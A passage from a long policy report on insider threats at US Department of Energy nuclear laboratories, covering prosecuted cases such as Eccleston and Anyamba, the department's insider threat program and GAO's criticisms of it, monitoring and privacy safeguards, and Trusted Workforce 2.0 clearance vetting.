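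Charles Eccleston had worked for DOE and then for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. The commission fired him in 2010, and he moved to the Philippines. In 2013 he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and offered more than 5,000 email accounts from an American energy agency for $18,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Sentenced to Prison*. He claimed to be a current employee with a Top Secret clearance and said he would try China, Iran or Venezuela if the embassy was not interested.

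Undercover FBI agents bought about 1,200 of the addresses for $5,000. Analysts later found that all of them were publicly available. Eccleston then offered to design spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick particular people into opening something harmful. He chose nuclear energy conferences as the bait and picked out DOE employees who, he said, had access to information on nuclear weapons or materials. In January 2015 he sent the emails to about 80 DOE employees, some of them at laboratories. He thought the link in the emails would install a virus, but it came from the FBI and was harmless.

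He expected about $80,000 for this, but Philippine authorities detained him that March. According to JURIST's *Former US government employee charged with attempted cybercrime against US agency* (2015), a grand jury had indicted him on four felony counts. He pleaded guilty to one, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit the $9,000 he had received from the FBI.

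Eccleston was no longer an insider by DOE's definition, because he had no authorized access. But he still had his knowledge of the department, which helped him choose targets and write emails that its staff might open.

### What a sting can prove

Stings suit nuclear cases because the FBI ends up with the secrets and prosecutors have an undercover agent's recordings to play in court. Those recordings also reveal much less about intelligence methods than the evidence against Theodore Hall, the wartime spy at Los Alamos, who escaped prosecution because that evidence would have revealed American codebreaking.

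The undercover operations against Eccleston and Mascheroni are better evidence of what each man was willing to do than of what he could have done. Eccleston's first offer was nearly worthless, and the FBI supplied the supposed virus. A real buyer might have sent him away. The government replies that he went to the embassy on his own initiative and had other customers in mind. Mascheroni also brought up nuclear weapons unprompted, on video. This counters the suspicion that agents talked the two men into crime, but it does not show how much danger they posed.

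Stings also catch people who look for a buyer clumsily. Oakley telephoned three French offices, and Mascheroni put his offer in an email. An offer to a hostile government may never reach the FBI. Klaus Fuchs also volunteered, but he found a real Soviet contact and spied for seven years.

### Lies about foreign ties

Jianyu Huang worked in an unclassified nanotechnology center at Sandia and had no access to classified information. Sandia required employees to talk to its counterintelligence office before official foreign travel and to get permission before taking government equipment abroad. In June 2011 Huang told a counterintelligence officer that he would not take any government electronics to a conference in China, but he took a DOE laptop. Customs officers seized it from his baggage when he returned on 18 July.

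Prosecutors also accused Huang of using DOE equipment from 2009 to 2012 to do research for Chinese universities and businesses, and of embezzling electronic files, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Sandia Corporation Scientist Sentenced for Taking Government Property to China*. His lawyer said he had often collaborated with foreign scientists as part of his job at the center, KRWG's *New Mexico scientist sentenced in stolen research case* (2014) reported. Huang pleaded guilty to two of the eight counts, those concerning his false statement and the laptop, so no court ruled on the more serious allegation about the research.

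He was sentenced to a year and a day, the same as Marjorie Mascheroni. The extra day helps the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on sentences longer than a year.

On 6 June 2018, Turab Lookman, then a Los Alamos employee, falsely told a counterintelligence officer that he had not applied to the Thousand Talents Program or been recruited by it. The Chinese government uses the program to recruit people with access to foreign technology. Lookman received five years of probation and had to stay in New Mexico for that time, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation*. The department announced no charge of passing information to China.

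Portia Anyamba, a former brigadier general in the South African Air Force, worked in the national security program office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2023 and 2024. While applying for a clearance, she took direction from South Africa's civilian intelligence agency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Oak Ridge National Laboratory Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison* (2026). On the application, she denied any continuing contact with a foreign national and any contact with foreign government representatives in the past seven years. She also asked her references not to "mention anything about the embassy."

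In February 2024 FBI agents watched her meet an officer of that agency in Knoxville. The officer arranged another meeting for November and reminded her to bring "the laptop". Agents stopped her just before the meeting and took the computer. The department did not say what was on it, or whether she had already given South Africa anything of value.

False-statement charges attract prosecutors because a form or an interviewer's testimony is usually enough to prove them, without disclosing secrets. Prosecutors must show that the person knowingly lied about something that mattered to an official decision. Laboratory rules also create many occasions for such lies, since employees answer questions about foreign contacts before trips and on clearance forms. Huang, Lookman and Anyamba each lied in answer to such a routine question.

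A conviction for lying to a counterintelligence officer does not establish what the lie concealed. Lookman may have hidden a job application that embarrassed him or something much worse, and his plea is consistent with both. Such a lie is a good reason to take away someone's access, but it is weak evidence of spying, and officials should not describe people convicted of it as spies.

### The arrest at Hanford

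On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ashton Ellaboudy, a 51-year-old DOE employee in Richland, Washington. Richland is next to Hanford, where the government once made plutonium and now manages the cleanup. Prosecutors accuse him of trying to help the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls Yemen's capital. The Department of Justice's *Department of Energy Employee Arrested in Washington State* (2026) describes the allegations, which he has not yet had a chance to answer in court.

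The FBI began investigating after learning that he had bought ingredients and components commonly used in homemade explosives. Investigators say he also bought drone parts. According to the complaint, the FBI learned in December 2024 that he had taken sick leave and blamed exposure to highly concentrated nitric acid, which bomb makers use. Prosecutors say he flew to Oman in September 2025 and crossed into Yemen on an official passport from an earlier job with the Army Corps of Engineers. DOE's Hanford manager said the site was never in danger.

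If the allegations are true, Ellaboudy offered his skills, so an inventory of documents or disks would not have revealed anything. But his employers had records of his sick leave and his old passport. An unusual illness is rarely suspicious by itself, but it would have been more suspicious to someone who also knew about the purchases.

### Tips, monitoring and vetting

Outsiders clearly exposed two of the ten people. French diplomats reported Oakley, and police found Quintana's papers while investigating her roommate. The government has not said who gave the FBI the information about Ellaboudy's purchases.

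The Mascheroni and Eccleston cases began with visits to embassies. The Department of Justice did not say in its announcements how the FBI learned of either visit. Venezuela's government was hostile to Washington in 2007, so its diplomats seem less likely to have reported Mascheroni than French diplomats were to report Oakley. The FBI may have been watching the Venezuelan embassy or had a source inside it.

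Counterintelligence officers played the largest part in the Huang, Lookman and Anyamba cases. Huang's promise to leave his equipment at home was on record before customs officers found the laptop, but it is unclear whether anyone had told them to look for it. The US attorney in New Mexico credited the FBI with identifying Lookman. In Anyamba's case, the FBI already knew of the South African officer, and agents who follow a foreign intelligence officer can discover whom he meets.

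Prosecutors have not said that computer monitoring or a routine clearance reinvestigation started any of the nine cases. Los Alamos's software flagged Lee's file transfers in 1993, but staff ignored the alert. Vetting came closest to working in the case of Anyamba, whose clearance was still pending when agents stopped her. Her false answers led to a charge, but nobody has said that the background check raised the first suspicion.

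Criminal cases are an unfair test of monitoring and vetting, even though this record looks bad for both. Six of the nine investigations began before DOE set up its insider threat program in 2014. When software detects an employee sending files to a personal account, the employee is usually disciplined or loses a clearance, and the case never reaches court. Vetting works best when it keeps out unreliable applicants, who then never become insiders. Prosecutors also have good reason not to reveal how an investigation began.

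Several colleagues knew about Mascheroni's threats, which suggests that people who know an insider can notice trouble that doesn't appear in records. But he had left the laboratory long before, so no supervisor was responsible for him. His wife still had a clearance, and an investigator reviewing it might have heard about the threats from the couple's friends.

### Cases that never reach court

Very few insider incidents lead to prosecution, and most are mistakes that would not justify charges. DOE counted about 100 serious incidents in 2017 alone, but only one person in the table, Lookman, committed a crime between 2016 and 2020. The table may also be missing some prosecutions, especially minor ones that officials did not announce.

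Some suspects, like Hall, never face charges because a trial would expose secrets. When prosecutors drop a case for this reason, the public usually never hears of it. The table also omits people who lose a clearance over suspicious foreign contacts or resign before investigators finish.

The largest gap in the prosecution record is undetected spying. No case in the table establishes that a weapons secret reached a foreign government. In the two cases where someone tried to sell Restricted Data, the buyer was an FBI agent. Investigators never established what happened to Lee's tapes. The record would look the same whether the laboratories had lost nothing since 2000 or several competent spies had gone unnoticed. The rate of espionage therefore cannot be calculated from the number of convictions, and a year without an arrest is little evidence that security is working.

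## The insider threat program, 2011–2026

DOE created its insider threat program because of a leak unrelated to its laboratories. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents that she had copied from military networks. She had authorized access to those networks, and nobody noticed the copying while it was happening.

### From the Army leak to a DOE order

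In October 2011 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587. The order directed agencies to appoint a senior official to oversee the protection of classified information on their computers, and to set up programs to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence lead jointly.

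The task force issued 26 minimum standards in November 2012. They cover the senior official's duties, program staff, access to records, monitoring of computer users, analysis of the monitoring results, and awareness training for cleared employees. The task force places each agency in one of three stages, depending on which standards it meets: establishment, initial operating capability, or full operating capability.

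DOE followed with Order 470.5 in June 2014. The president's order was about classified information, but DOE extended its program to people, buildings, equipment and nuclear material. DOE wanted the program, which added no guards or locks, to connect existing offices such as personnel, cybersecurity and counterintelligence, because each might have only part of the information about a case. At Los Alamos in the 1990s, computer staff had an alert about Wen Ho Lee's file transfers and the FBI had an allegation that he had helped China with codes, but neither knew what the other had.

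The 2014 order put a senior official in charge of the program. It also set up an Analysis and Referral Center, to collect information from across the department, and Local Insider Threat Working Groups at the sites.

### What happens to a warning sign

DOE replaced the 2014 order with Order 470.5A in December 2024. In a hypothetical case, monitoring software on a classified network at Livermore shows an engineer copying 2,000 files in one evening from a project she left the previous year.

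Under the Department of Energy order, the software must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, save the full content of emails and data exports, and keep copies of files. It must also raise alerts when a user does something unusual. The center runs this monitoring on classified networks that connect to the department's wider system. On networks that don't connect to it, the site runs software that the center has approved and passes on what it finds.

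Analysts at the center then decide whether to refer the alert. They can draw on personnel files, travel records and past security violations. The engineer may simply have been handing over her old work. If the analysts still have doubts, they refer the matter to Livermore's working group, which must confirm receipt and update the center every 30 days until it resolves the case.

The group includes federal managers and specialists in personnel, physical security, cybersecurity and clearances. Its chair can be a federal or contractor employee. The site's senior counterintelligence officer is also a member and has a "right of first refusal", which lets the officer check for a link to a foreign power or international terrorism before anyone else acts. The others can act first only in urgent circumstances, such as a danger to life or the loss of nuclear material.

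If the officer finds a foreign link, counterintelligence staff take over and tell the rest of the group only enough to keep it aware of the case. DOE's intelligence office refers the case to the FBI under section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1995, which requires agencies to report signs that secrets may have reached a foreign power. If there is no foreign link, the group gathers the facts and decides who should respond. Cybersecurity staff might end the engineer's access to the old project, her managers might discipline her, and the personnel security office might review her clearance.

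Warnings can also come from the site, such as a colleague's concern or an unpaid debt. The group must report significant, substantiated concerns to the center if they fall into any of 11 categories, including suspected espionage, sudden unexplained wealth, lies on security forms, unauthorized data transfers and unexplained disappearances.

The right of first refusal has a good rationale, because a supervisor who asks the engineer about the files could lead the engineer to destroy evidence, as Lee did when he realized he was under suspicion. But Lee also kept his access to weapons secrets for more than two years because officials did not want to alert him. DOE lets each site set its own review procedure, and DOE's definition of the right sets no deadline. The loss of government assets counts as urgent, so a site could cut off someone who was copying files, but it would have to decide quickly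 and with little evidence.

The process fixes one failure in the Lee case, because an alert like the one in 1993 should now reach a counterintelligence officer. It does not reduce the number of alerts, so analysts would still have had to pick Lee out of the many other users whom the Los Alamos software flagged every week.

### Seven unmet standards

In May 2023, GAO reported that DOE had not met seven of the 26 minimum standards almost nine years after setting up the program. The table lists each gap and what DOE has done about it since.

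| Standard | Gap that GAO reported | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly awareness training for cleared staff | The 2014 order did not make training annual, and sites varied | Order 470.5A requires training within 30 days and every year after |
| Proof that staff completed it | Many contractors kept their own records, so DOE could not fully check | Sites must verify completion and supply records on request |
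| Regular oversight reviews | DOE had no formal process | The senior official must arrange reviews and decides how often |
| Monitoring of all classified networks | Coverage was incomplete | Order 470.5A requires it, including on stand-alone networks |
| Access to sensitive records | DOE had no procedure for requesting material such as law enforcement files | Sites must write procedures with the center |
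| Privacy and civil liberties training for program staff | Training was informal and varied by site | Sites must train staff within 12 months, "or as availability permits" |
| Annual report to the energy secretary | DOE had produced none since its report on 2017 | DOE resumed the reports, beginning with 2022 |

Six of the seven changes are written requirements. Only the annual reports are evidence that somebody did the work.

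The monitoring gap is the most serious of the seven. DOE officials told GAO that they did not know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had, so DOE could not calculate what share of its classified networks it was monitoring. A stand-alone network might be a few computers in one locked room that connect only to each other. This protects them from outside hackers, but not from the people who use them. Officials said they had ways to deal with a problem on an unmonitored network if they learned of it by other means, but this does little to protect against someone who copies files without being noticed.

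An official in the counterintelligence office estimated that fully covering the classified and unclassified networks would take another $50 million for software and equipment and $5 million for 20 more analysts over five years. The monitoring contractor's price was similar, at about $54 million to cover 50,000 users for the same period. That would be 2,500 users for each new analyst. The analysts could look into only a few alerts, so the software's rules for raising alerts would matter more than how much it recorded.

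### Advice that DOE did not follow

DOE had known about most of these problems for years. Carnegie Mellon University, NASA, the National Insider Threat Task Force and DOE's own Office of Enterprise Assessments assessed the program between 2015 and 2022. GAO identified about 50 important findings and recommendations in their work, and DOE had no list showing which it had acted on.

In 2015, DOE hired a NASA unit that evaluates other programs. By September 2021, 16 of the 18 risks and challenges the unit had found in its first year were still unresolved. The unit stopped work the next month and ended the agreement in May 2022, three years early, because DOE had not provided documents or acted on its advice. According to NASA's interview notes, program officials said that documentation was unnecessary because staff already knew what to do, and that more of it could lead to more accountability.

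Carnegie Mellon's reviewers said DOE had made progress in training the program's staff, and DOE officials said they used the reviews to write a strategic plan for 2017 to 2020. But the program had completed only 10 of the plan's 55 tasks when it stopped tracking them after 2019. In 2021 a senior security official told staff to stop drafting the next plan.

Money was another problem. The program office had an average budget of $3 million a year from 2018 to 2022, and half of that paid for contractor support. DOE then asked Congress to cut the office's budget to $1.5 million, and later to $1 million. The local working groups had no dedicated money. One group described its duties to GAO as an "unfunded mandate," though some chairs said their groups had enough money.

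### Two offices in charge

GAO and other reviewers thought the program's main weakness was that two offices ran it. The senior official was in the security office (formally the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security). The Analysis and Referral Center was in the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which funded the center and reported separately to the energy secretary.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) found that the senior official responsible for the whole program did not have the clearance to enter the intelligence office's areas. He also had no classified email account, though an intelligence official noted that he had never asked for one. He therefore could not see most of what the program found, and he depended on the center's deputy director to tell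 him about the most severe cases.

Intelligence officials told GAO that the program did not need access to their case system and should be kept separate from counterintelligence investigations. That is reasonable for an active espionage case, where each additional reader adds risk, but it makes less sense for the rest of the program's work, because most of the incidents DOE counted in 2017 were unintentional.

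The center also lacked information from the sites. The inspectors found four referrals on which the center had received no update from the local group. One working group chair told GAO that the site reported nothing directly to the center. Sandia was the only one of the eight nuclear weapons sites whose management contract did not include the 2014 order.

The center's director told the inspectors that contractors kept silent because they feared losing their contracts if they reported problems. Baker and Hamilton found the same incentive among individual employees at Los Alamos in 2000. Order 470.5A now requires contractors to report, but DOE can't easily make them eager to, since it also judges their performance and decides whether to extend their contracts.

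### GAO's five closed recommendations

By the spring of 2026, GAO had closed five of the seven recommendations it made in 2023. According to GAO, DOE had resumed annual reports, given the senior official clearer authority over the program, adopted a department-wide approach, spelled out contractors' duties and told its offices to identify the resources they use.

GAO closed four of those five mainly because of the text of Order 470.5A. The clearest example is its recommendation that the senior official identify everything the department spends on the program, which GAO closed because the new order directs the official to make sure that DOE's offices do this. Writing a duty into an order is progress, since GAO had blamed much of the trouble on vague instructions. But DOE's record between 2014 and 2023 is a good reason to wait for results before considering a problem solved.

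DOE had only partially addressed the other two recommendations. It still had to set up a way to track recommendations from all its reviewers, and it planned to update the tracking every quarter. It also had to assess whether the program had enough people, money and technology. GAO was waiting to see what the senior official and the program's steering committee would recommend to the secretary.

### Whether the split is over

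Order 470.5A, issued in December 2024, formally put the Analysis and Referral Center inside the insider threat program and under the senior official. But the intelligence office still paid for the center's staff, technology and buildings, and the senior official had to direct it "in coordination with" the intelligence director. Counterintelligence cases also stayed in the intelligence office's own channels. The order narrowed the split between the program and the intelligence office, but a senior official who wanted more analysts still had to persuade that office to pay for them, a problem GAO had described in 2023.

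The Department of Energy (2026) went much further in an order on its intelligence work, approved on 23 February 2026. The director of intelligence and counterintelligence is now the senior official for insider threats and responsible for carrying out the program. The order cites a memo approving the program's transfer out of the security office. One person now has both the authority and the budget for the center. According to GAO, DOE had already reassigned the senior official's job three times since 2013, so this is the fourth move and the first out of the security office.

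In March 2022 the director of national intelligence advised DOE to make the program a stand-alone office, saying that an effective program is not subordinate to either security or counterintelligence. DOE instead put the program under its intelligence office. A practical argument for this is that the intelligence office already had the analysts and the software, and a new office would have had to depend on it for both.

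The new arrangement will probably help most with spies and stolen data. Its value against careless employees or threats of violence is less clear, because counterintelligence officers do not train for those problems. Personnel staff and ordinary employees may also be slower to confide in an intelligence office than in a security office. The change also removes a source of complaints from which inspectors learned a good deal. When two offices shared the program, the security office had reason to object if the center withheld information.

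DOE also has to reconcile its own rules, because Order 470.5A still makes the security office responsible for funding and supporting the program's policy staff. The February order does close the gap in contracts like Sandia's. DOE must put the order's requirements in every laboratory management contract, and GovWin's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026) lists support for the insider threat program among them.

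### The Santa Barbara case

The Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, develops sensors and measurement equipment for the nuclear weapons program. It is part of the Nevada National Security Sites, and the contractor Mission Support and Test Services runs it. On 16 October 2026, NNSA proposed a penalty of $196,350 against the contractor for mishandling classified information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. One of the four violations was at Severity Level I, the category for violations that harmed national security or had a high potential to do so. Two were at Level II and one at Level III.

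Officials have not said what the information was or whether anyone saw it without authorization. The contractor has 30 days after receiving the notice to respond and can contest the findings or ask for a smaller penalty.

The notice appears to follow from an investigation that the Department of Energy (2025) announced in a letter to the contractor, about staff at the laboratory who processed classified information on unapproved computer systems. The dates in the letter and the notice make up this timeline:

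- In March 2024 the contractor discovered the problem.
- On 5 August 2024 it recorded the incident as closed in DOE's security database.
- In February 2025 it reported the closure to DOE's intelligence office.
- In June 2025 DOE investigators visited the laboratory.
- On 10 September 2025 DOE opened a formal investigation.
- On 16 October 2026 NNSA issued the notice.

DOE has not said when the staff began using the unapproved systems, so nobody outside the government can calculate how long the problem went undetected. The case does show how long the response took, which was about 31 months from discovery to the proposed penalty.

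That delay is not unusual. An earlier contractor for the same Nevada organization disclosed classified information without authorization in 2010, and NNSA did not propose a fine until September 2014 (Jacobson, 2014, *NNSA Proposes $110,000 Fine for Security Incident at Nevada National Security Site*). Investigators need time to establish the facts because a contractor can challenge them, but a fine proposed years later does little to change the behavior of the people involved.

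The six-month gap between closing the incident and reporting the closure to the intelligence office is more worrying, because counterintelligence is supposed to look at a case before anyone else acts on it. The letter gives a date only for the report of the closure, so the intelligence office may have known about the incident earlier. If it did not, the contractor finished its response before the specialists who look for foreign involvement had heard of the case.

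The laboratory was also slow to report an accident. In June 2023 an explosive test destroyed a containment vessel there, and managers did not tell the facility manager until 16 March 2024, according to the Department of Energy (2024). That was a safety failure, and DOE has not linked it to the classified information, which the contractor discovered in the same month. But the nine-month delay is documented, and the managers on site could hardly have missed what happened.

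User activity monitoring might not have caught the security problem. If nobody had approved a computer for classified work, the center might not have known that the computer needed classified monitoring software. Monitoring on unclassified networks might catch this kind of mistake, and in 2023 DOE planned to extend it to all of them by 2027. Somebody would still have to inspect a stand-alone computer in person to find the problem.

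### Privacy and whistleblowers

Keystroke monitoring also collects a great deal of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Under Order 470.5A, only insider threat staff who need the records for their work may see them. Computers must display a notice of monitoring. DOE must publish a Privacy Act notice describing what it collects about people, and its chief privacy officer must assess the program's privacy risks every year. On stand-alone classified networks, a site must consult its lawyers before approving the rules that trigger an alert.

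Training is the weakest of these safeguards. A site can take up to a year to train new program staff in privacy law and civil liberties, so they could handle colleagues' records for months before receiving it. Of the working group chairs GAO interviewed in 2022, one gave staff briefings on civil liberties twice a year, while another offered nothing beyond what headquarters provided.

The protection for whistleblowers is weaker. The order requires the program to follow whistleblower laws, but has no specific procedure for cases where the suspect has recently reported wrongdoing. It lists "significant disgruntlement and grievances with co-workers or leadership" as a warning sign. An angry employee may well be a risk, and several people on the list of prosecuted insiders had grievances. But the description would also fit an engineer who has spent a year complaining that her managers ignore a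 safety problem.

Suppose this engineer's managers mention her attitude to the working group, and the group asks for her computer records. Those records might include her draft complaint to the inspector general. The order lets a site add a lawyer, a privacy official or a representative of the inspector general to its working group, but does not require any of them. As a simple safeguard, a lawyer outside the employee's chain of command could check for recent complaints before the group opens her records.

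The February 2026 order makes outside checks more important. The intelligence director, who runs the program, now decides when it should monitor unclassified networks, in coordination with the chief information officer, and arranges the reviews of whether it respects privacy and civil liberties. The director must also appoint a civil liberties and privacy officer for the department's intelligence work, but that officer is not independent of the director. The inspector general and GAO are, and both reported serious faults in the program in 2023.

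## Clearance investigations and continuous vetting, 2018–2026

An insider threat working group can send a worrying case to the federal office that granted the employee's clearance. Since 2018 the government has been changing how such offices check new applicants and keep checking people who already have access.

### Applying for a Q clearance

A metallurgist without a clearance who is offered a job working on plutonium parts at Livermore can't apply for a Q clearance herself. The laboratory has to request one and show that the job requires it. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors may not restrict a job to people who already hold a clearance, but their advertisements must warn applicants about the investigation.

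DOE can grant a Q clearance without a new investigation to someone who has a Top Secret clearance from another agency, if that clearance is based on an investigation less than five years old. The government calls this reciprocity. DOE can also restore a clearance that someone gave up for ordinary reasons within the past 24 months, if the person has an updated questionnaire with no new problems, a recent negative drug test and an investigation less than seven years old.

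The metallurgist can't use either shortcut, so she fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. A false answer is a crime, as Portia Anyamba learned when she applied at Oak Ridge.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, conducts most of DOE's background investigations. Its investigators check a person's answers against records and what others say about that person. They may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, according to *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by a former CIA and National Security Agency official.

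The file then goes to a DOE personnel security specialist, who weighs it against 13 national guidelines. This step is called adjudication. The guidelines fall roughly into three groups:

- **Loyalties and ties:** allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for another country, and outside activities.
- **Behavior and health:** sexual behavior, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, and finances.
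- **Honesty and care with information:** personal conduct, handling of protected information, and use of computers.

Each guideline describes a concern, the facts that raise it and the facts that can ease it. If the metallurgist owes $30,000 in unpaid medical bills, she has a financial problem that someone might exploit. But if an illness caused the debt and she is keeping to a repayment plan, the specialist can reasonably decide that the debt doesn't matter much. Hiding the debt would be worse, because it would also raise doubts about her honesty.

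The specialist has to document the reasoning. If the concerns remain, DOE must, before denying the clearance, offer the applicant administrative review, the same process it uses to revoke one.

### The end of the five-year reinvestigation

Until recently, DOE reinvestigated Q holders every five years and L holders every ten. A Q holder who ran into trouble a month after an investigation might not be investigated again for nearly five years unless he or someone else reported it. ClearanceJobs (2018), a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported that Top Secret reinvestigations of DOE contractor staff were taking 551 days, excluding the slowest tenth.

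In March 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. A committee of senior officials, the Performance Accountability Council, runs it. The reform's main change is to replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which draws on three sources of information.

Automated checks of criminal, credit, travel and other records run for as long as a person holds a clearance and raise an alert when something new appears.

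Through its Rap Back service, short for "Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back", the FBI keeps an employee's fingerprints and notifies DOE of new entries, such as arrests, in the employee's criminal record. An employee who refuses to give new fingerprints for the service can lose their clearance. Rap Back may miss an offense if the police didn't take fingerprints.

Employees also have to report certain events themselves, including arrests, serious money problems, unofficial foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. This duty is older than the reform, but the automated checks have made it easier to enforce because they can alert DOE to an arrest that an employee has not reported.

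DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Agencies had already nearly stopped ordering them, scheduling 7,716 from January to March 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026. Cleared employees still update their questionnaires every five years.

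### How far DOE has got

Department of Energy (DOE) Order 472.2A, which covers clearances, remained in force after the August 2026 overhaul of security directives, and the new security order cites it as current. The contract for Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, still listed it after several of the canceled orders were removed. The current text dates from June 2022, with limited changes in October 2024.

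Order 472.2A requires DOE's personnel security offices to carry out continuous vetting. In its FAQ, the department said it expected to enroll everyone with a clearance in Rap Back by 30 September 2022. The page still gives that date as a forecast and describes reinvestigations every five years, so it is a poor guide to DOE's progress since then.

Agencies across the government have enrolled nearly all their national security staff in an intermediate version of continuous vetting. The council expects to move them to the full version in fiscal year 2028, although it originally planned to finish the whole reform by the end of fiscal year 2026, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz, 2026).

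Czyz blamed much of the delay on the National Background Investigation Services, a computer system that the Defense Department expected to complete in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on it and the systems it is meant to replace, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting.

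### An arrest and what follows

If police arrest a Q-cleared engineer at Los Alamos for drunk driving and take his fingerprints, Rap Back notifies DOE.

Someone first has to check that the alert is about the right person and whether DOE already knew about the arrest. If the engineer reported it on Monday morning, the alert only confirms what he said. If he didn't, his failure to report it is a problem in addition to the drinking.

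The personnel security office then asks him for an explanation, often in writing, and collects the police and court records. It may also send him to a psychologist for an evaluation. DOE used to call its conversation with him an interview, but changed the word to "consultation" when it revised the rules for these cases (part 710 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). DOE published the revision in July 2024 as *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2024), and it took effect that August.

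Many cases end at this stage. A single, promptly reported arrest with no sign of a wider drinking problem may have no consequences for the engineer. If his answers leave doubts, the local director of security can recommend suspending his clearance, and a senior DOE manager decides whether to do so. If he refuses to cooperate, DOE can withdraw the clearance without evaluating the drinking.

Suspension takes effect before anyone has ruled on the facts. The engineer can't do classified work, and his employer has to give him unclassified work or send him home. This is hard on someone who turns out to be fit for access, but the alternative is to let him keep access to weapons data while officials decide, as they did with Wen Ho Lee.

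DOE then sends the engineer a letter listing its concerns. He has 20 days to ask for a hearing. If he doesn't, the manager decides based on the file, and the engineer has 30 days to ask for a review of that decision.

An administrative judge in DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals conducts the hearing. The engineer can bring a lawyer and call witnesses, such as his supervisor, his wife or a counselor. Since the 2024 revision, the rules no longer call for holding hearings near a DOE site or taking testimony in person where possible, because judges already heard most witnesses by video. Video saves travel but makes it slightly harder to judge whether someone is telling the truth about his drinking.

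Either side can appeal the judge's decision to a three-member panel, whose ruling is final. If the engineer loses, he can ask DOE to reconsider after a year.

### What decides these cases

DOE can revoke a clearance over an unresolved doubt, so once it has raised a legitimate concern, the clearance holder has to resolve it. An engineer charged with drunk driving may lose his clearance even if the criminal court dismisses the charge, because DOE's administrative judge is assessing how he is likely to behave in the future.

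Under the alcohol guideline, a person has a good case if they admit the problem, follow the recommended treatment and can show that they have changed their drinking over a meaningful period. Stopping two weeks before the hearing won't persuade many judges. Test results and testimony from people who see them outside work help, because their own word is the evidence most in doubt.

The personal conduct guideline covers the failure to report the arrest. It gives credit to someone who corrects an omission promptly and before officials confront him with it. An engineer who reports the arrest a day late has a much stronger case than one who admits it only after DOE shows him the record.

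As in the Human Reliability Program, though, an employee who has a drinking problem but no arrest record may keep quiet, because asking for help could start an inquiry.

In 2024, DOE also extended Part 710 to people in "sensitive positions" to carry out a 2017 executive order. These are jobs in which someone could seriously harm national security even without access to classified information. The administrator of an important unclassified network might hold one. DOE received no comments on the proposal.

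The revision also gave contractor employees, who make up most of DOE's workforce, the right to appeal if they believe an agency acted against their clearance in retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. Federal employees already had this right. An appeal is an improvement, but it protects employees less than an independent check before the clearance is suspended.

DOE also removed the text of the 13 guidelines from the regulation, explaining that the printed version might become outdated. It must now send a copy of the guidelines with the letter that lists its concerns.

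### How long a clearance takes

All the figures in the table leave out the slowest tenth of cases, as government statistics usually do, following a method that Congress set in 2004. The Top Secret figures are the ones relevant to the metallurgist's Q clearance.

| Period | Who | Type of case | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | DOE | Initial Top Secret | 105 |
| October 2023–September 2024 | DOE | Initial Top Secret | 144 to 174, depending on the quarter |
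| January–March 2025 | DOE | Top Secret reinvestigation | 239 |
| January–March 2025 | Whole government | Initial Top Secret | 206 |
| July–September 2025 | Whole government | Initial Top Secret | 220 |
| January–March 2026 | Whole government | Initial Top Secret | 148 |
| April–June 2026 | Whole government | Initial Top Secret | 146 (projected) |

The 2022 figure comes from ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022), and the fiscal year 2024 range comes from a later ClearanceJobs article. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) reports 239 days for reinvestigations and 96 days for DOE's initial Secret clearances, which are equivalent to an L.

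DOE was somewhat faster than the government as a whole in 2024, but its applicants waited much longer than in 2022. The government-wide average for early 2025, which GAO highlighted in its February 2026 testimony, was 92 days over the goal of 114. The average has since fallen sharply, but the latest figure is about twice the council's new target of 75 days.

Leaving out the slowest cases lowers the average considerably. If nine applicants wait 100 days each and a tenth waits 500, the official average is 100 days and the true average is 140. In 2026 the council began reporting every case. For April to June, the investigation stage alone took an average of 67 days for Top Secret and similar cases under the old method and 82 under the new one.

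The timeliness figures are also unreliable. GAO checked data from seven agencies, including DOE, for one quarter of 2024 and found 86 percent of it inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). It concluded that much of what the government reported between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. The recent improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but a ten-day difference between two agencies may only reflect errors in the data.

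The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of the people in vetting can start work after a quick preliminary check, before a final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. Starting early helps less at a weapons laboratory. The metallurgist could begin unclassified work, but she couldn't see the plutonium parts she was hired to work on unless DOE gave her temporary access.

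### Alerts and the backlog

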